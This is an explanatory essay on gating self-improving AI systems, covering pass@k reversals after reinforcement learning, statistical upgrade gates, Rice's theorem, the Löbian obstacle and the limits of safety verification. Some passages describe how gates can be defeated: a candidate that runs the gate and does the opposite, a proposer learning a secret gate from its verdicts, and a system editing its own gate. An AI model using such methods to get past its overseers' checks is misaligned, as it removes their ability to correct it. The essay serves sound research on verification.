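On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks, the final agent solved 82.1% of tasks it had not seen during the search. An agent found by the same kind of search with a fixed evaluator solved 75.0%. Executable tests graded both agents, so this is good evidence that a changing evaluator helped the search find a better agent.

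The evidence is weaker where AI evaluators also marked the final results. A panel of four AI reviewers accepted 40.5% of the Red Queen agent's papers and 21.8% of the fixed-evaluator agent's, but no human reviewers saw the papers. The strictest reviewer accepted 5% and 1%, respectively. For mathematical proofs, the ranking depends on the measure. The Red Queen prover had a higher average grade than a human-designed prover, at 4.33 out of 7 against 4.07, but only 48.3% of its proofs earned full marks, compared with 55.0% of the other prover's. When the grader used in the Red Queen prover's own search is excluded, its average falls to 4.03, just below the other prover's 4.08. The standard errors on the average grades are about 0.4, so the experiment can't establish which prover is better.

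The Red Queen search clearly succeeded in correcting one known bias. The reviewer from the fixed-evaluator search accepted AI-written papers 1.4 to 1.9 times as often as human-written ones. The Red Queen search gave later reviewers extra credit for rejecting AI-written papers that their predecessors had accepted, and the resulting reviewer accepted both kinds at similar rates. The researchers had to notice the bias before they could reward its removal. If the fixed verdicts and the evaluator share a mistake, comparing them won't reveal it. To use this method for travel plans, someone would first have to collect reliable verdicts on travel plans.

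### One attempt or twenty

Even with a fixed set of tasks and perfect marking, the verdict can depend on how many attempts each system gets. Suppose the old system solves each of ten problems with probability 0.2. The new one solves five of them with probability 0.9 and never solves the other five. If pᵢ is a system's chance of solving problem i in one attempt, and attempts are independent, the share of problems it can expect to solve at least once in k attempts is

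average over i of [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ].

Researchers call this measure pass@k.

| Attempts per problem | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 45% |
| 3 | 48.8% | 49.95% |
| 4 | 59.0% | 50.0% |
| 20 | 98.8% | 50.0% |

The new system is more than twice as good with one attempt, but the old one overtakes it at the fourth attempt and solves nearly everything by the twentieth.

Which system is better depends on how the attempts are used. If they are proofs in Lean, a computer can check all twenty and keep any that is valid, so the old system is more useful despite the extra computation. The new system is better for a traveller who wants one itinerary and can't check it. A majority vote among the attempts may not help. If the old system gives the right answer 20% of the time and one particular wrong answer 30% of the time, more attempts make the vote more likely to produce that wrong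 answer.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this kind of reversal in real models. They compared models of up to 32 billion parameters before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks a model's answers and training makes successful attempts more likely. The tests covered mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the originals overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, the original 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem.

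Yue and colleagues concluded that the training made models more efficient at finding solutions they could already reach but did not give them new ways of reasoning. Training on a stronger model's outputs did expand the range of problems a model could solve.

### The dispute over new abilities

In mathematics, a model with hundreds of attempts may reach the right number by luck, despite faulty reasoning. Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems that the models had solved in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. The original model had at least one properly reasoned solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained one for 23 of 25, so luck doesn't explain the result there. It also can't easily explain the results in programming, where an answer has to pass a series of tests. But *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning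 in Base LLMs* (2025) proposes a version of pass@k that also scores the reasoning, and concludes by that measure that the training does promote correct reasoning.

The total score can also stay flat or fall while a model learns to solve new problems, because the model can lose the ability to solve others. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems through training. The model became able to solve some problems it had failed in all 256 attempts, but lost the ability to solve others. Training only on problems it had failed in all of eight attempts raised the 256-attempt score above the original model's, whereas training on easier problems could lower it.

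*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) proposes a way that new abilities could arise from old ones. If a solution needs 20 steps and the model gets each one right 70% of the time, about one attempt in 1,250 succeeds. Even with 256 attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is only 18%. If training raises the reliability of each step to 95%, a single attempt succeeds 36% of the time. The model can then solve a problem that was practically out of reach, without having learned any new kind of step.

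On the other side, Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, proves that under certain conditions the reversal is unavoidable. In this model, a system has several strategies and picks one at random for each attempt. Training changes the probability w(j) of choosing strategy j according to

new w(j) ∝ old w(j) · exp(τ · f(j)),

where f(j) is the strategy's average success over all problems and τ measures the amount of training. The probabilities must add up to 1, so favouring one strategy means using another less.

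The ten-problem example fits this model. Suppose the old system uses strategy A in two attempts out of nine and strategy B in the rest. A solves the first five problems 90% of the time, and B solves the other five about 26% of the time. The old system then solves each problem 20% of the time. A succeeds more often on average, so with enough training the system uses only A, as the new system does.

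Liu proves that if each strategy is the only one that can solve certain problems, any increase in single-attempt success makes at least one problem harder. If the hardest problems depend entirely on strategies with below-average success, the original system must outperform the upgraded one when both get enough attempts. But if one strategy is at least as good as the others on every problem, training can favour it without making any problem harder.

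Liu concludes that reinforcement learning can shift the set of problems a model can solve but cannot widen it. This assumes that the strategies are fixed. In Liu's theoretical model, training changes how often a system uses a strategy but never how well the strategy works, so the improvement from 70% to 95% per step is excluded by assumption. The theorem explains why reversals happen, but it doesn't establish that new abilities are impossible.

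Other recent results suggest the effect depends on the problem. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) finds that training helps where the model's most common answer is right and hurts where the right answer appears but is not the most common. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reports that training changed what models output without reshaping how they represent arithmetic errors internally. A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), describes a consensus that reinforcement learning mostly sharpens what a model can already do, but may produce new behaviour near the limit of its competence. For a developer choosing between two versions, the practical lesson is to test with the number of attempts users will get.

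### Statistical gates

Once the developer has settled on a score, statistics can limit the risk of mistaking luck for improvement. The usual requirement is

P( J(q) ≥ J(p) ) ≥ 1 − δ,

where δ is a small tolerance such as 0.05. The probability comes from the random choice of test tasks, since two fixed systems don't change from one test to the next. A practical gate therefore guarantees that it will accept a system that is no better than the old one with probability at most δ. It must also replace the true score J with something measurable:

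U(s) = average of r(s, z) over tasks z drawn from a stated distribution,

where r(s, z) is the mark, between 0 and 1, that system s gets on task z.

When each answer is either right or wrong, the test depends only on the tasks that one system gets right and the other gets wrong. If the new system is no better overall, it should win at most half of these tasks, apart from chance. Suppose there are 20 such tasks and the new system wins 15. A fair coin gives at least 15 heads in 20 tosses about 2.1% of the time, so a gate with a tolerance of 5% would accept the upgrade.

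Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, apply such tests to a long series of upgrades by dividing the total tolerance δ among the attempts. An equal split works if the developer knows how many attempts there will be. If not, attempt k can get the allowance

αₖ = δ / (k(k + 1)).

The fractions 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on add up to 1, so the chances of wrongly accepting an upgrade at each attempt add up to at most δ. The chance of ever accepting an upgrade that is no better than its predecessor is no greater than that sum. This holds even if earlier results influence later proposals, provided that the developer fixes each candidate before testing it and each test is valid given everything that happened before.

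With δ = 0.05, the first three allowances are 2.5%, 0.83% and 0.42%. Winning 15 of 20 would be enough on the first attempt but not on the second. Rejected candidates use up their allowance too, so a developer can't keep proposing changes until one passes by chance.

Wu and colleagues tried the method on a program that sorts photographs into 100 categories. Each round, they trained three copies with different settings, chose the most promising one and compared it with its parent on 25,000 random draws from a reserved pool of images. In the first round, only the new version was right on 3,941 draws and only the parent on 954, so the gate accepted the new version. The second candidate had looked slightly better in development, but only it was right on 401 draws and only its parent on 405, so the gate kept the parent. On another set of about 12,800 images, the accepted upgrade raised accuracy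 from 65.4% to 77.4%, and the rejected one would have added 0.04 percentage points.

The paper also revises a result from its first version, which reported a gain of 5.5 points on the CIFAR-100 images. That figure came from using a different baseline. In 30 properly matched pairs of training runs, the average gain was 1.5 points, and the researchers now treat the experiment as exploratory.

### The cost of certainty

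A strict gate needs a lot of evidence to recognise small improvements. Under one standard test that Wu and colleagues analyse, a gate with allowance α is sure to accept a real gain of μ with probability at least 1 − β if the number of test tasks exceeds

(2/μ²) · (√ln(1/α) + √ln(1/β))².

With α = 2.5% and β = 10%, a gain of ten percentage points requires about 2,400 tasks, and a gain of one point about 236,000. The version of SWE-bench that most researchers use has 500. Tests that focus on the tasks where two systems differ can need fewer, but they can't make tiny differences conclusive. The Huxley agent's lead of 34 tasks to 32 over the Darwin agent would fail at any of the allowances above. Even if the agents differed only on those two tasks, chance alone would give Huxley both of them one time in four.

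The value of this caution depends on the candidate changes. In 2,000 simulated searches for the best settings of a numerical program, a quick check on eight tasks accepted at least one worthless or harmful change in 76.5% of searches. The statistical gate accepted none, and its final program was slightly better, solving 77.7% of tasks rather than 75.8%, but it used about nine times as many evaluations. When the researchers made the accuracy requirement stricter, the quick check made no errors and produced an equally good program, so the gate's extra evaluations brought no benefit.

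In another set of simulations, dividing the allowance across all attempts prevented more false acceptances than applying a 5% limit to each test separately. But nearly all the false acceptances it prevented were of changes that had no effect, and it also rejected some useful changes, which made the final systems worse. A developer who can easily undo a bad change may reasonably prefer the separate 5% limits.

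### Keeping the set of possible systems small

A different problem arises when a system can keep making itself more flexible. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) gives the example of a learner that uses a polynomial to separate points on a line into two classes, and may raise the polynomial's degree whenever that improves its score. A polynomial of degree 99 can reproduce any labelling of 100 points, even a random one, so a perfect fit to those points doesn't guarantee accuracy on new ones.

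The standard measure of this flexibility is the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that a family of models can label in every possible way. For polynomials of degree d on a line, it is d + 1. The researchers consider the family G of every model that the system could reach through its own modifications. They prove that

a learning guarantee that holds for every data distribution exists if and only if VC(G) is finite.

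Under the guarantee, a system given enough examples will probably come close to the best model in the family. The guarantee requires an overall limit on flexibility across all the versions the system can reach. A system that can always add one more degree has no such limit, even if each version's flexibility is finite.

They propose a gate with two conditions. The developer first fixes a family of models with VC dimension at most K and accepts only upgrades that stay within it. An upgrade must also satisfy

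error(q) ≤ error(p) − (2ε + τ)

on a separate set of n validation examples. Here τ is the smallest improvement worth having. The margin ε is proportional to √((K + ln(1/δ))/n) and is large enough that, with probability at least 1 − δ, no model in the family has a measured error more than ε from its true error. The formula includes 2ε because chance may have flattered the new system and penalised the old one. Every accepted upgrade then lowers the true error by at least τ. If the error starts at 30%, the best model in the family has an error of 10% and τ is one percentage point, there can be at most 20 upgrades.

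Unlike the method of Wu and colleagues, this gate can use the same validation examples any number of times, because the margin already covers every model in the family. But the margin has to be much larger. For a language model with billions of weights, K would be far larger than any realistic n, so the margin would exceed 100% and no upgrade could pass. The theorem concerns guarantees that hold for every possible distribution of data. Large networks often do well on real data without such a guarantee, so an infinite VC dimension doesn't mean a system will fail to learn.

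Both methods require the gate to stay fixed or to change only under equally strict rules. A system that could edit the gate might remove the limit on its own flexibility.

### What a statistical certificate covers

A statistical certificate covers the chosen score, averaged over the kind of tasks in the sample. For a travel planner, the score might be the share of plans that users rate as good, and the sample might come from last year's requests. The certificate limits the chance that a higher rating on such requests was luck. It doesn't cover next year's requests if people start travelling differently, or harm that the ratings don't record. It also covers only the version tested, so another copy trained with the same settings needs a new test.

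The guarantee that quality never falls over a series of upgrades holds only if every upgrade is scored the same way. With enough test problems like the ten in the example, a gate that allows one attempt per problem would certify the change from the old system to the new one. If the developer then switched to twenty attempts per problem, the gate would certify the change back to the old one.

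## Why no automatic gate accepts all and only improvements

A statistical gate measures a chosen score because nobody can write down the true score, J. Even if someone wrote down J and everyone accepted the formula as the meaning of "reasons better", no automatic gate could accept every improvement and reject everything else, because J may depend on what a program does over an unlimited time. Moser and colleagues prove this with a score so simple that nobody could dispute its meaning, and they provide a Lean version of their main theorems.

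### A candidate that does the opposite of the verdict

The score in the proof looks at a single input:

J(p) = 1 if p, given the input 0, eventually stops and outputs 1; otherwise J(p) = 0.

Let the old program p output 0, so that J(p) = 0. A new program q is an improvement if it outputs 1. The gate V may work in any way at all, as long as it always finishes with a verdict. Now let q be the following program:

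1. Run the gate on the pair (p, q).
2. If the gate accepts, output 0.
3. If the gate rejects, output 1.

If the gate accepts q, then q outputs 0 and is no better than p, so the gate is not sound. If the gate rejects q, then q outputs 1 and is an improvement, so the gate is not complete. Step 1 requires q to contain a description of itself, which Kleene's recursion theorem shows is always possible.

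The same argument works for any score that depends only on what a program computes, provided that one program can score higher than another. For travel planners, q would run the gate, then plan like a bad planner if the gate accepts it and like a good one if the gate rejects it. The argument doesn't cover scores that depend on something else, such as code length, since a computer can easily check that a new version is shorter.

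### Rice's theorem

Rejecting every candidate that contains a copy of the gate doesn't solve the problem, because the problem doesn't depend on such candidates. In 1953, Henry Rice proved that if some programs have a given property of behaviour and others don't, no program can decide for every program whether it has that property. "Scores higher than p" is a property of this kind once p is fixed. Moser and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem about single candidates is close to a restatement of Rice's.

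The proof of Rice's theorem builds a candidate from a planner g that is better than the current one and any other computation c. The candidate first runs c, then plans exactly as g does. It is an improvement if c finishes, but it never produces a plan if c runs forever. A gate that classified all such candidates correctly could therefore determine whether any given computation finishes, which Alan Turing proved no program can do. For example, if c searches for a counterexample to a mathematical conjecture, the gate would have to settle the conjecture to classify the planner.

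A sensible developer would reject this candidate without determining whether it is an improvement, because a useful planner has no reason to begin with an unrelated search. Rejecting it is safe, though it may mean losing a real improvement. The theorem rules out a gate that judges every possible program correctly, but a developer may never need to judge most of them.

### Searching, flipping coins and keeping the gate secret

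Finding one improvement looks easier than judging every candidate, so Moser and colleagues consider a search procedure that can read the code of the program generating the proposals. The procedure must return an improvement whenever the proposals include one, and must never return anything else.

This is also impossible, but Rice's theorem alone doesn't prove it. The proof uses a generator that proposes a program q first and then only copies of p. The program q computes what the search procedure will return, then outputs 0 if the result is q and 1 otherwise. If the search returns q, then q is no better than p. If the search returns something else or gives up, then q was an improvement and the search missed it.

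Adding randomness doesn't help. Suppose a gate flips coins and gives the wrong verdict on any pair of programs at most a third of the time. If it always finishes, each pair involves only finitely many sequences of coin flips. An ordinary program could work through them all, add up the probability of acceptance and accept if the total is at least one half. That program would be a gate that never makes a mistake, which cannot exist. So every randomised gate errs more than a third of the time on some pair. (A statistical certificate doesn't contradict this, because it concerns an average score over a stated set of tasks.)

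A developer could also keep the gate's code secret. Some candidate would still defeat the gate, but the system proposing upgrades couldn't construct it from the code. Moser and colleagues point out that this protection weakens as the proposer learns from past verdicts. Secrecy is still worth having, because a bad candidate does no harm if the system never proposes it.

### Time limits make the question decidable

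The difficulty disappears if the score has a time limit. Let J_T(p) be 1 if p outputs 1 within T steps, and 0 otherwise. Suppose there are at most B proposals and the generator has a fixed time to produce each one. The gate can run p and every proposal for T steps and return the first proposal that scores higher than p. Moser and colleagues prove that this procedure always finishes, that any program it returns improves J_T, and that it finds an improvement if the list contains one.

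The self-defeating candidate no longer works. The gate has to run each candidate for up to T steps, so the gate itself takes more than T steps. A candidate that ran the gate inside itself would run out of time and score 0. The limits can grow with the system, as long as the gate can calculate them in advance.

The result extends to a planner that interacts with its surroundings if the possible actions and observations are finite in number, the number of steps is fixed, the computation in each step is capped, and all probabilities and rewards are exact fractions. The planner's expected reward is then a finite sum. But with ten possible observations at each of 20 steps, the sum may have 10²⁰ terms. A real gate would have to estimate it from a sample, which brings back the risk of error.

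### Three accepted updates that make a system worse

A gate can be perfect for the time-limited score and still let the true score fall. Moser and colleagues construct an example in which every update raises one and lowers the other. With six tasks, it works as follows:

| Version | Right within the limit | Right but too slow | Wrong | Time-limited score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p₀ | none | tasks 1–6 | none | 0 | 6 |
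| p₁ | task 1 | tasks 2–5 | task 6 | 1 | 5 |
| p₂ | tasks 1–2 | tasks 3–4 | tasks 5–6 | 2 | 4 |
| p₃ | tasks 1–3 | none | tasks 4–6 | 3 | 3 |

Each update makes one slow answer fast and breaks another slow answer. The gate tests each version on all six tasks, but it counts slow answers as failures, so it can't detect when a slow answer becomes wrong. Over three updates, the time-limited score rises from 0 to 3 while the true score falls from 6 to 3. None of the programs refers to itself or tries to deceive the gate.

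A stricter rule forbidding any update that turns a right answer into a wrong one would not prevent this with the same time limit, because no version loses a task that its predecessor solved in time. A longer limit would reveal the loss at once, so Moser and colleagues suggest a short limit for routine updates and an occasional test with a longer one. They leave open how much damage could build up between the longer tests if the proposer learns when they happen.

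The example also depends on how much a late answer is worth under J, which computability theory can't determine. If an answer is worthless once the train has left, the time-limited score is the right one and all three updates are real improvements.

### What a gate that demands proof will miss

A sound but incomplete gate is easy to build, since a gate that rejects everything never makes a false acceptance. A more useful gate accepts an upgrade only if a fixed, reliable checker confirms an accompanying proof that J(q) > J(p). The Gödel machine has a gate of this kind. Such a gate is sound if its axioms are true, but Moser and colleagues show that it misses infinitely many improvements for the score J in their theorem.

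To see why, suppose the gate missed only finitely many. A program could list every pair the gate would ever accept by trying all possible proofs, shortest first. Adding the missing pairs by hand would give a complete list of improvements. Fix q as a program that outputs 1. The list would pair this q with exactly those programs p for which J(p) = 0. One could then find out whether a given program ever outputs 1 by running it while watching the list. Eventually it would either output 1 or appear on the list paired with q. But no method can answer that question for every program, so the gate must miss infinitely many improvements.

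Many of the missed improvements replace a program that runs forever but cannot be proved to. The replacement is better, but proving this requires proving that the old program will never produce the right output.

This result gives little indication of how many useful upgrades a developer would lose. Two programs that differ only in an unused line count as different programs, so infinitely many missed improvements could be minor variants of a few. For an assistant that always stops after a fixed number of tokens, the main obstacles to a proof are the proof's length and the lack of a formula for J.

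### Trusting a successor that uses the same logic

A gate based on proof has another problem if the upgrade will itself decide which proofs to act on. Let S be the formal system in which the old version reasons, and suppose its successor will also use S. Before handing over, the old version should be able to establish that everything the successor proves is true:

for every statement A: if S proves A, then A.

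Each instance of this can be written formally as "if S proves A, then A". But by Löb's theorem, if S proves that instance for some statement A, it also proves A. A consistent system therefore can't prove every instance, because it would then prove false statements such as 0 = 1. The instance for 0 = 1 is equivalent to the consistency of S, which Gödel showed a consistent system of this kind can't prove. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) concludes that a proof system can prove these instances only for statements it can already prove.

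This difficulty is the Löbian obstacle, which Yudkowsky and Herreshoff described in 2013. *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness* (Weaver, 2013) describes a machine that may act only once it has established a statement A. The machine builds an assistant that reasons in the formal system S and reports a proof of A. The machine can conclude that S proves A, but not that A is true. It has to obtain the proof and check every line, even though it already knows the check will succeed.

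For a single report, this is often feasible, since proof checkers routinely handle millions of lines. But a successor that acts independently will rely on proofs that the old version never sees, so the old version must trust them all in advance. It could do so if its logic had an extra axiom that the successor's logic is sound. The successor would lack that axiom and could approve only a still weaker successor, so the logic would lose strength with every upgrade.

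Other proposals avoid this decline by giving up something else. Weaver replaces "true" with "assertible", which means roughly that a perfect justification exists. A system extended this way can prove that all its theorems are assertible. But it has no general rule for inferring A from "A is assertible", so the designer must separately allow the machine to act on assertible statements. Another option lets the successor prove theorems but not act on them, which limits the parts of itself that the machine may rewrite.

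For successors that do act, Weaver assigns a number to each one's standard of justification, and each number is one more than the next. Ordinary whole numbers can't decrease forever, so these numbers have no definite values. Weaver calls the construction nonstandard and doubts that the problem, as usually posed, has a standard solution.

*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) drops assumptions about knowledge and belief that most formal models of agents rely on. *Tiling agents in causal graphs* (Soares, 2014) describes agents that can approve successors like themselves, but only in environments they can prove have certain properties. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) settles for approximate trust over a limited period.

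Löb's theorem doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities instead of proofs. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) sketch results in which such agents have no reason to modify themselves. One result assumes that the environment rewards only outward behaviour and that the agent's separate decisions never work against each other. Demski and colleagues call this use of the second assumption "bold and unjustifiable", because it amounts to assuming that the agent believes its own decisions are good, and they go on to look for weaker assumptions.

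The obstacle arises when a system has to give a successor general authority to act on the successor's own proofs, using only the logic they share. It doesn't stop a verified compiler from compiling itself, because the compiler's theorem concerns the translation of programs, not the truth of everything a logic can prove. It also doesn't stop developers from keeping a fixed proof checker outside the system and trusting it for reasons of their own, as they do with Lean's kernel.

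### Statistical gates over an endless series of changes

If a gate can't be certain, it could accept a small risk of error in each round. Scrivens (2026) argues in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* that this too must eventually fail. The paper is about separating safe changes from unsafe ones, but the same mathematics applies to separating good upgrades from bad ones.

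Let δₙ be the probability that the gate accepts a bad change in round n, and tₙ the probability that it accepts a good one. Over an endless series, the developer wants the sum of the δₙ to be finite, so that the total risk is limited, and the sum of the tₙ to be infinite, so that improvement never stops. Suppose that the gate judges each change by some measurements, and that good and bad changes often produce the same measurements. Under a condition on this overlap, Scrivens proves that

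tₙ ≤ C · δₙ^β,

where C and β depend on the overlap and β is less than 1. If δₙ shrinks like 1/n², or like any other power of 1/n above the first, the tₙ shrink so fast that their sum is finite too. The gate then accepts only a limited number of good changes, however long the series continues. Scrivens acknowledges that the result can fail if δₙ shrinks more slowly, for example like 1/(n ln² n).

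There is also a limit for a finite series. If the measurements of good and bad changes follow bell curves whose centres are Δ standard deviations apart, and the δₙ add up to B over N rounds, the sum of the tₙ is at most

N · Φ( Φ⁻¹(B/N) + Δ ),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. With Δ = 1, B = 1 and a million rounds, the limit is about 87. Even if every proposal were good, the gate could expect to accept only 87 of them.

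This calculation keeps Δ fixed, but a developer can increase it by testing each candidate more thoroughly. If the overlap comes from independent noise in the tests, 23 times as many test runs would raise Δ from 1 to about 4.8, and the limit from 87 to about 500,000. Scrivens's argument is much stronger when the measurements leave out whatever makes a change bad, since extra tests don't help in that case.

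Scrivens recommends a different gate, the "ball verifier", which starts from a system known to be safe by a margin m. If a change of size s in the weights can alter the system's behaviour by at most L · s, then every change smaller than m/L is safe. The gate accepts exactly those changes, so it never accepts an unsafe one, and checking the size of a change takes almost no time.

The ball verifier avoids the theorem because the theorem assumes that bad changes can produce measurements in any range that good changes can. That is false for the size of a change if all sufficiently small changes are safe. Scrivens presents this as the advantage of verification over classification, but the advantage comes from the established bound L, which gives the gate information that the classifiers lack. The ball verifier also sorts changes into two classes, and a classifier that measured the size of a change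 could apply the same rule.

The experiments don't compare the two approaches on equal terms. Scrivens (2026), in *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates*, tested 18 classifiers on a small neural network with 240 weights, which steered a simulated robot around obstacles. None met both of the long-run conditions, while the ball verifier accepted 500 changes in a row without an error. But the changes given to the ball verifier were about a thirtieth the size of those given to the classifiers. The larger changes were typically about 20 times too big for the ball, so the verifier would have rejected practically all of them.

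The gains from such small changes are also small. When the researcher searched for the best controller inside the ball, performance improved by about 3%. Searching beyond the ball requires choosing a new starting point and verifying its safety again. In a simulation of a robot arm, ten such stages raised the average reward by 4.31 points. The method can keep a system within a known safety margin, but improvement has to be measured separately.

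### The argument that general AI cannot be verified

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) models self-modification as a rule that turns each program into its successor. It proves that, for certain rules and safety properties, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the next modification will preserve the property. It then draws a much broader conclusion, that lasting safety can be certified only for a system whose behaviour has stopped changing.

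The theorem follows from Rice's, but the conclusion does not follow from the theorem. That no algorithm works for every program doesn't mean that there is no proof for a particular one. Here is a counterexample that satisfies all the paper's conditions. Let the property be "always finishes with an answer", and let the rule for modification be:

- Run the current program on the input 0.
- If it answers 0, the next version runs forever on every input.
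- If it gives any other answer, the next version gives the current version's answer to each input, plus 1.

Suppose each new version of a program runs the current version and adds 1 to its answer. If the current version never answers, neither does the next. No algorithm can decide, for every possible starting program, whether all the versions will finish with an answer. But if the first program answers 1 to everything, the next answers 2, the one after that answers 3, and so on. The behaviour changes at every step, and a short induction proves that every version finishes with an answer.

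Gumbau Mezquita also argues that any verifier that finishes can inspect only finitely many inputs, so a system could behave well on those and badly on all others. This is a danger for tests with a fixed list of questions. But a verifier can also check a proof that the code works on every input, as with insertion sort.

The paper allows for two exceptions. First, exhaustive search can check one fixed, finite system, although the search may be far too long to carry out. Chess, for example, has finitely many positions but too many to examine. Second, the impossibility may not apply if the system can modify itself only in a small, fixed set of ways. Developers of real systems can impose this restriction, though it may rule out some improvements.

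### Restricted upgrades and human judgement

Restrictions can make a question about infinitely many inputs easy to settle. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (Lu, 2026) gives an example in which a learner tries to copy a teacher that answers 0 or 1 to every whole number. The learner knows that the answer depends only on the number's last three binary digits. The teacher adds up some of these digits and answers 1 if the total is odd, so there are eight possible rules, one for each choice of digits.

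If the learner asks about 3, 5 and 6 and gets the answers 0, 1 and 1, two rules still fit, and they disagree about the number 1. If it asks about 1, 2 and 4 instead, each answer settles one digit, so the three answers prove that the learner agrees with the teacher on every whole number. Lu also proves that no general procedure can work out a sufficient set of questions from arbitrary programs, even when there are only two candidates and both always give an answer. The guarantee therefore depends on someone knowing how the possible rules are structured.

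A developer can use the same approach by permitting only the kinds of upgrade that the gate can judge, such as replacing the draft model in speculative decoding, or rewriting a routine and supplying a proof that its answers are unchanged. A sound gate that rejects many good upgrades may also be acceptable if the proposer can submit another version later. Developers can learn how often such a gate would reject useful upgrades only from experience with real proposals, because the theorems cover only the worst case.

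Moser and colleagues note that their theorems don't cover a gate that consults a person, because such a gate isn't a computable procedure. The theorems therefore leave open whether people judge upgrades any better. If a computer could reproduce a reviewer's verdicts, and the reviewer always decided by a deadline, the theorem would apply to that reviewer too. The practical reason to consult people is that they may know things that no one has put into the score, such as how tired small children get after two museums.

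The lack of a definition is a separate problem. Moser and colleagues' score is clearly defined, yet no automatic gate can decide every comparison based on it. With travel plans, the developer has the opposite problem. The developer can easily run two planners on a thousand requests with a time limit, and a computer could then apply any computable standard to the results. But time limits and restrictions on upgrades don't supply a standard for a good plan, and even a gate that could settle every mathematical question would still need one.

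## Whether the unspecified part grows with capability

The unspecified part of an upgrade is whatever people want from it that no available specification states. The developer of the travel planner has no standard for a good plan, but might hope that better AI and proof tools will eventually supply one. A more capable system also takes on new kinds of work, some of which will have no formal standard either. The unspecified part can therefore shrink by one measure while it grows by another.

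### Three measures

Suppose a system can do 100 kinds of task, and a computer can check the results of 60 of them against a specification. After several upgrades the system can do 1,000 kinds, 700 of them checkable. If n is the number of kinds it can do and c the number of checkable ones, then

number unspecified = n − c
share unspecified = (n − c)/n.

The number of unspecified kinds of task has risen from 40 to 300, while their share has fallen from 40% to 30%. A user who picks a task at random is therefore more likely to get a checked answer, but a reviewer who judges the unchecked work by hand must learn more than seven times as many kinds of task.

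A third measure gives each kind of task a weight for how much depends on it:

weighted share = (total weight of unspecified kinds) / (total weight of all kinds).

If every kind starts with a weight of 1, the weighted share starts at 40%. Suppose that after the upgrades people also let the system decide which projects to fund and which questions to study, so that the 300 unspecified kinds have an average weight of 5. The weighted share then rises to 1,500 out of 2,200, or about 68%.

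The number and share of uncheckable kinds of task both depend on how finely someone divides the tasks. Splitting each of the 700 checkable kinds in two lowers the uncheckable share from 30% to about 18%, although the system hasn't changed. Weighting the kinds avoids this problem if the weights of the parts add up to the weight of the whole. But deciding how much depends on each task takes the same kind of judgement that a specification was meant to replace.

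The number of unspecified kinds grows whenever systems acquire abilities faster than people can specify them. If a system acquires a new kinds of task, a share f of them come with a specification, and people meanwhile write specifications for s kinds that lacked one, the number changes by

a(1 − f) − s.

In the example, a is 900, so if f is 70% and s is 10, the number rises by 270 − 10 = 260. To keep it at 40, people would have to write 270 new specifications instead of 10.

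### Moves that nobody can list in advance

Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that nobody can list a better reasoner's moves in advance. A spectator who could predict every move of a much stronger chess player would be just as strong, because they could make the same moves. Yudkowsky calls this Vingean uncertainty, after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who found that he couldn't write realistic characters smarter than himself. A spectator who can't predict the moves can still be nearly certain that the stronger player will win.

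In one of Yudkowsky's thought experiments, a spectator assigns well-calibrated probabilities to Garry Kasparov's possible next moves. If a machine replaced Kasparov and picked moves at random with those probabilities, the spectator's forecasts would be just as well calibrated, but the machine would play far worse. The probabilities therefore leave out whatever makes Kasparov's moves good.

This is a problem for specifications that describe a method. The developer of the travel planner might require at least ten minutes for every change of trains. A better planner could find a four-minute change that is safe because the second train leaves from the same platform and another follows soon after. The rule would exclude that plan, and such rules will exclude more good plans as the planner improves.

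A specification of the result doesn't have this weakness. The rules of chess define checkmate, so people can use them to rank two programs that are both far stronger than any person. Vingean uncertainty therefore enlarges the unspecified part only where people specify methods because they can't specify results, as with travel plans and most professional advice.

### Concepts missing from the old specification

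A better reasoner may also rely on concepts that the old specification can't express. In the 1840s, before the germ theory of disease, a hospital could have required surgical instruments to have no visible dirt on them. A surgeon who knew about bacteria would want boiled instruments, but no rule about visible dirt can require that, because a shiny scalpel may or may not carry bacteria. In general, if L is the vocabulary of a specification,

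for all situations s and s′: if s and s′ agree on every term in L, then the specification treats them alike.

To prove that a new term can't be defined using old ones, logicians describe two situations that match in every old term but differ in the new one.

Most new concepts in mathematics don't cause this difficulty, because they abbreviate old ones. Anyone can rewrite a statement about prime numbers as a longer statement about multiplication. An AI system could invent a thousand mathematical concepts without going beyond what Lean can express, though people would still have to read the definitions. A better travel planner might instead use something nobody has recorded, such as how tiring a station is for people who dislike crowds. The old specification can't capture that, however it is reworded, until someone measures it.

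### Philosophy without a test

Wei Dai, who writes about AI and philosophy, argues that philosophical reasoning has no known test. *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019) compares it to a computer that may revise its answer any number of times. The computer solves a problem if it eventually stops revising and the final answer is right:

there is a step N such that, for all n ≥ N: answer(n) = the correct answer.

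An observer can't tell whether step N has passed. Philosophical debates look similar, since a new argument can overturn a position that seemed secure for centuries. Logical inductors also converge without a calculable deadline, but in mathematics a proof can settle the question. Philosophy has no accepted counterpart to a proof, and Dai adds that we don't understand what we are doing when we do philosophy, so we can't write down the method.

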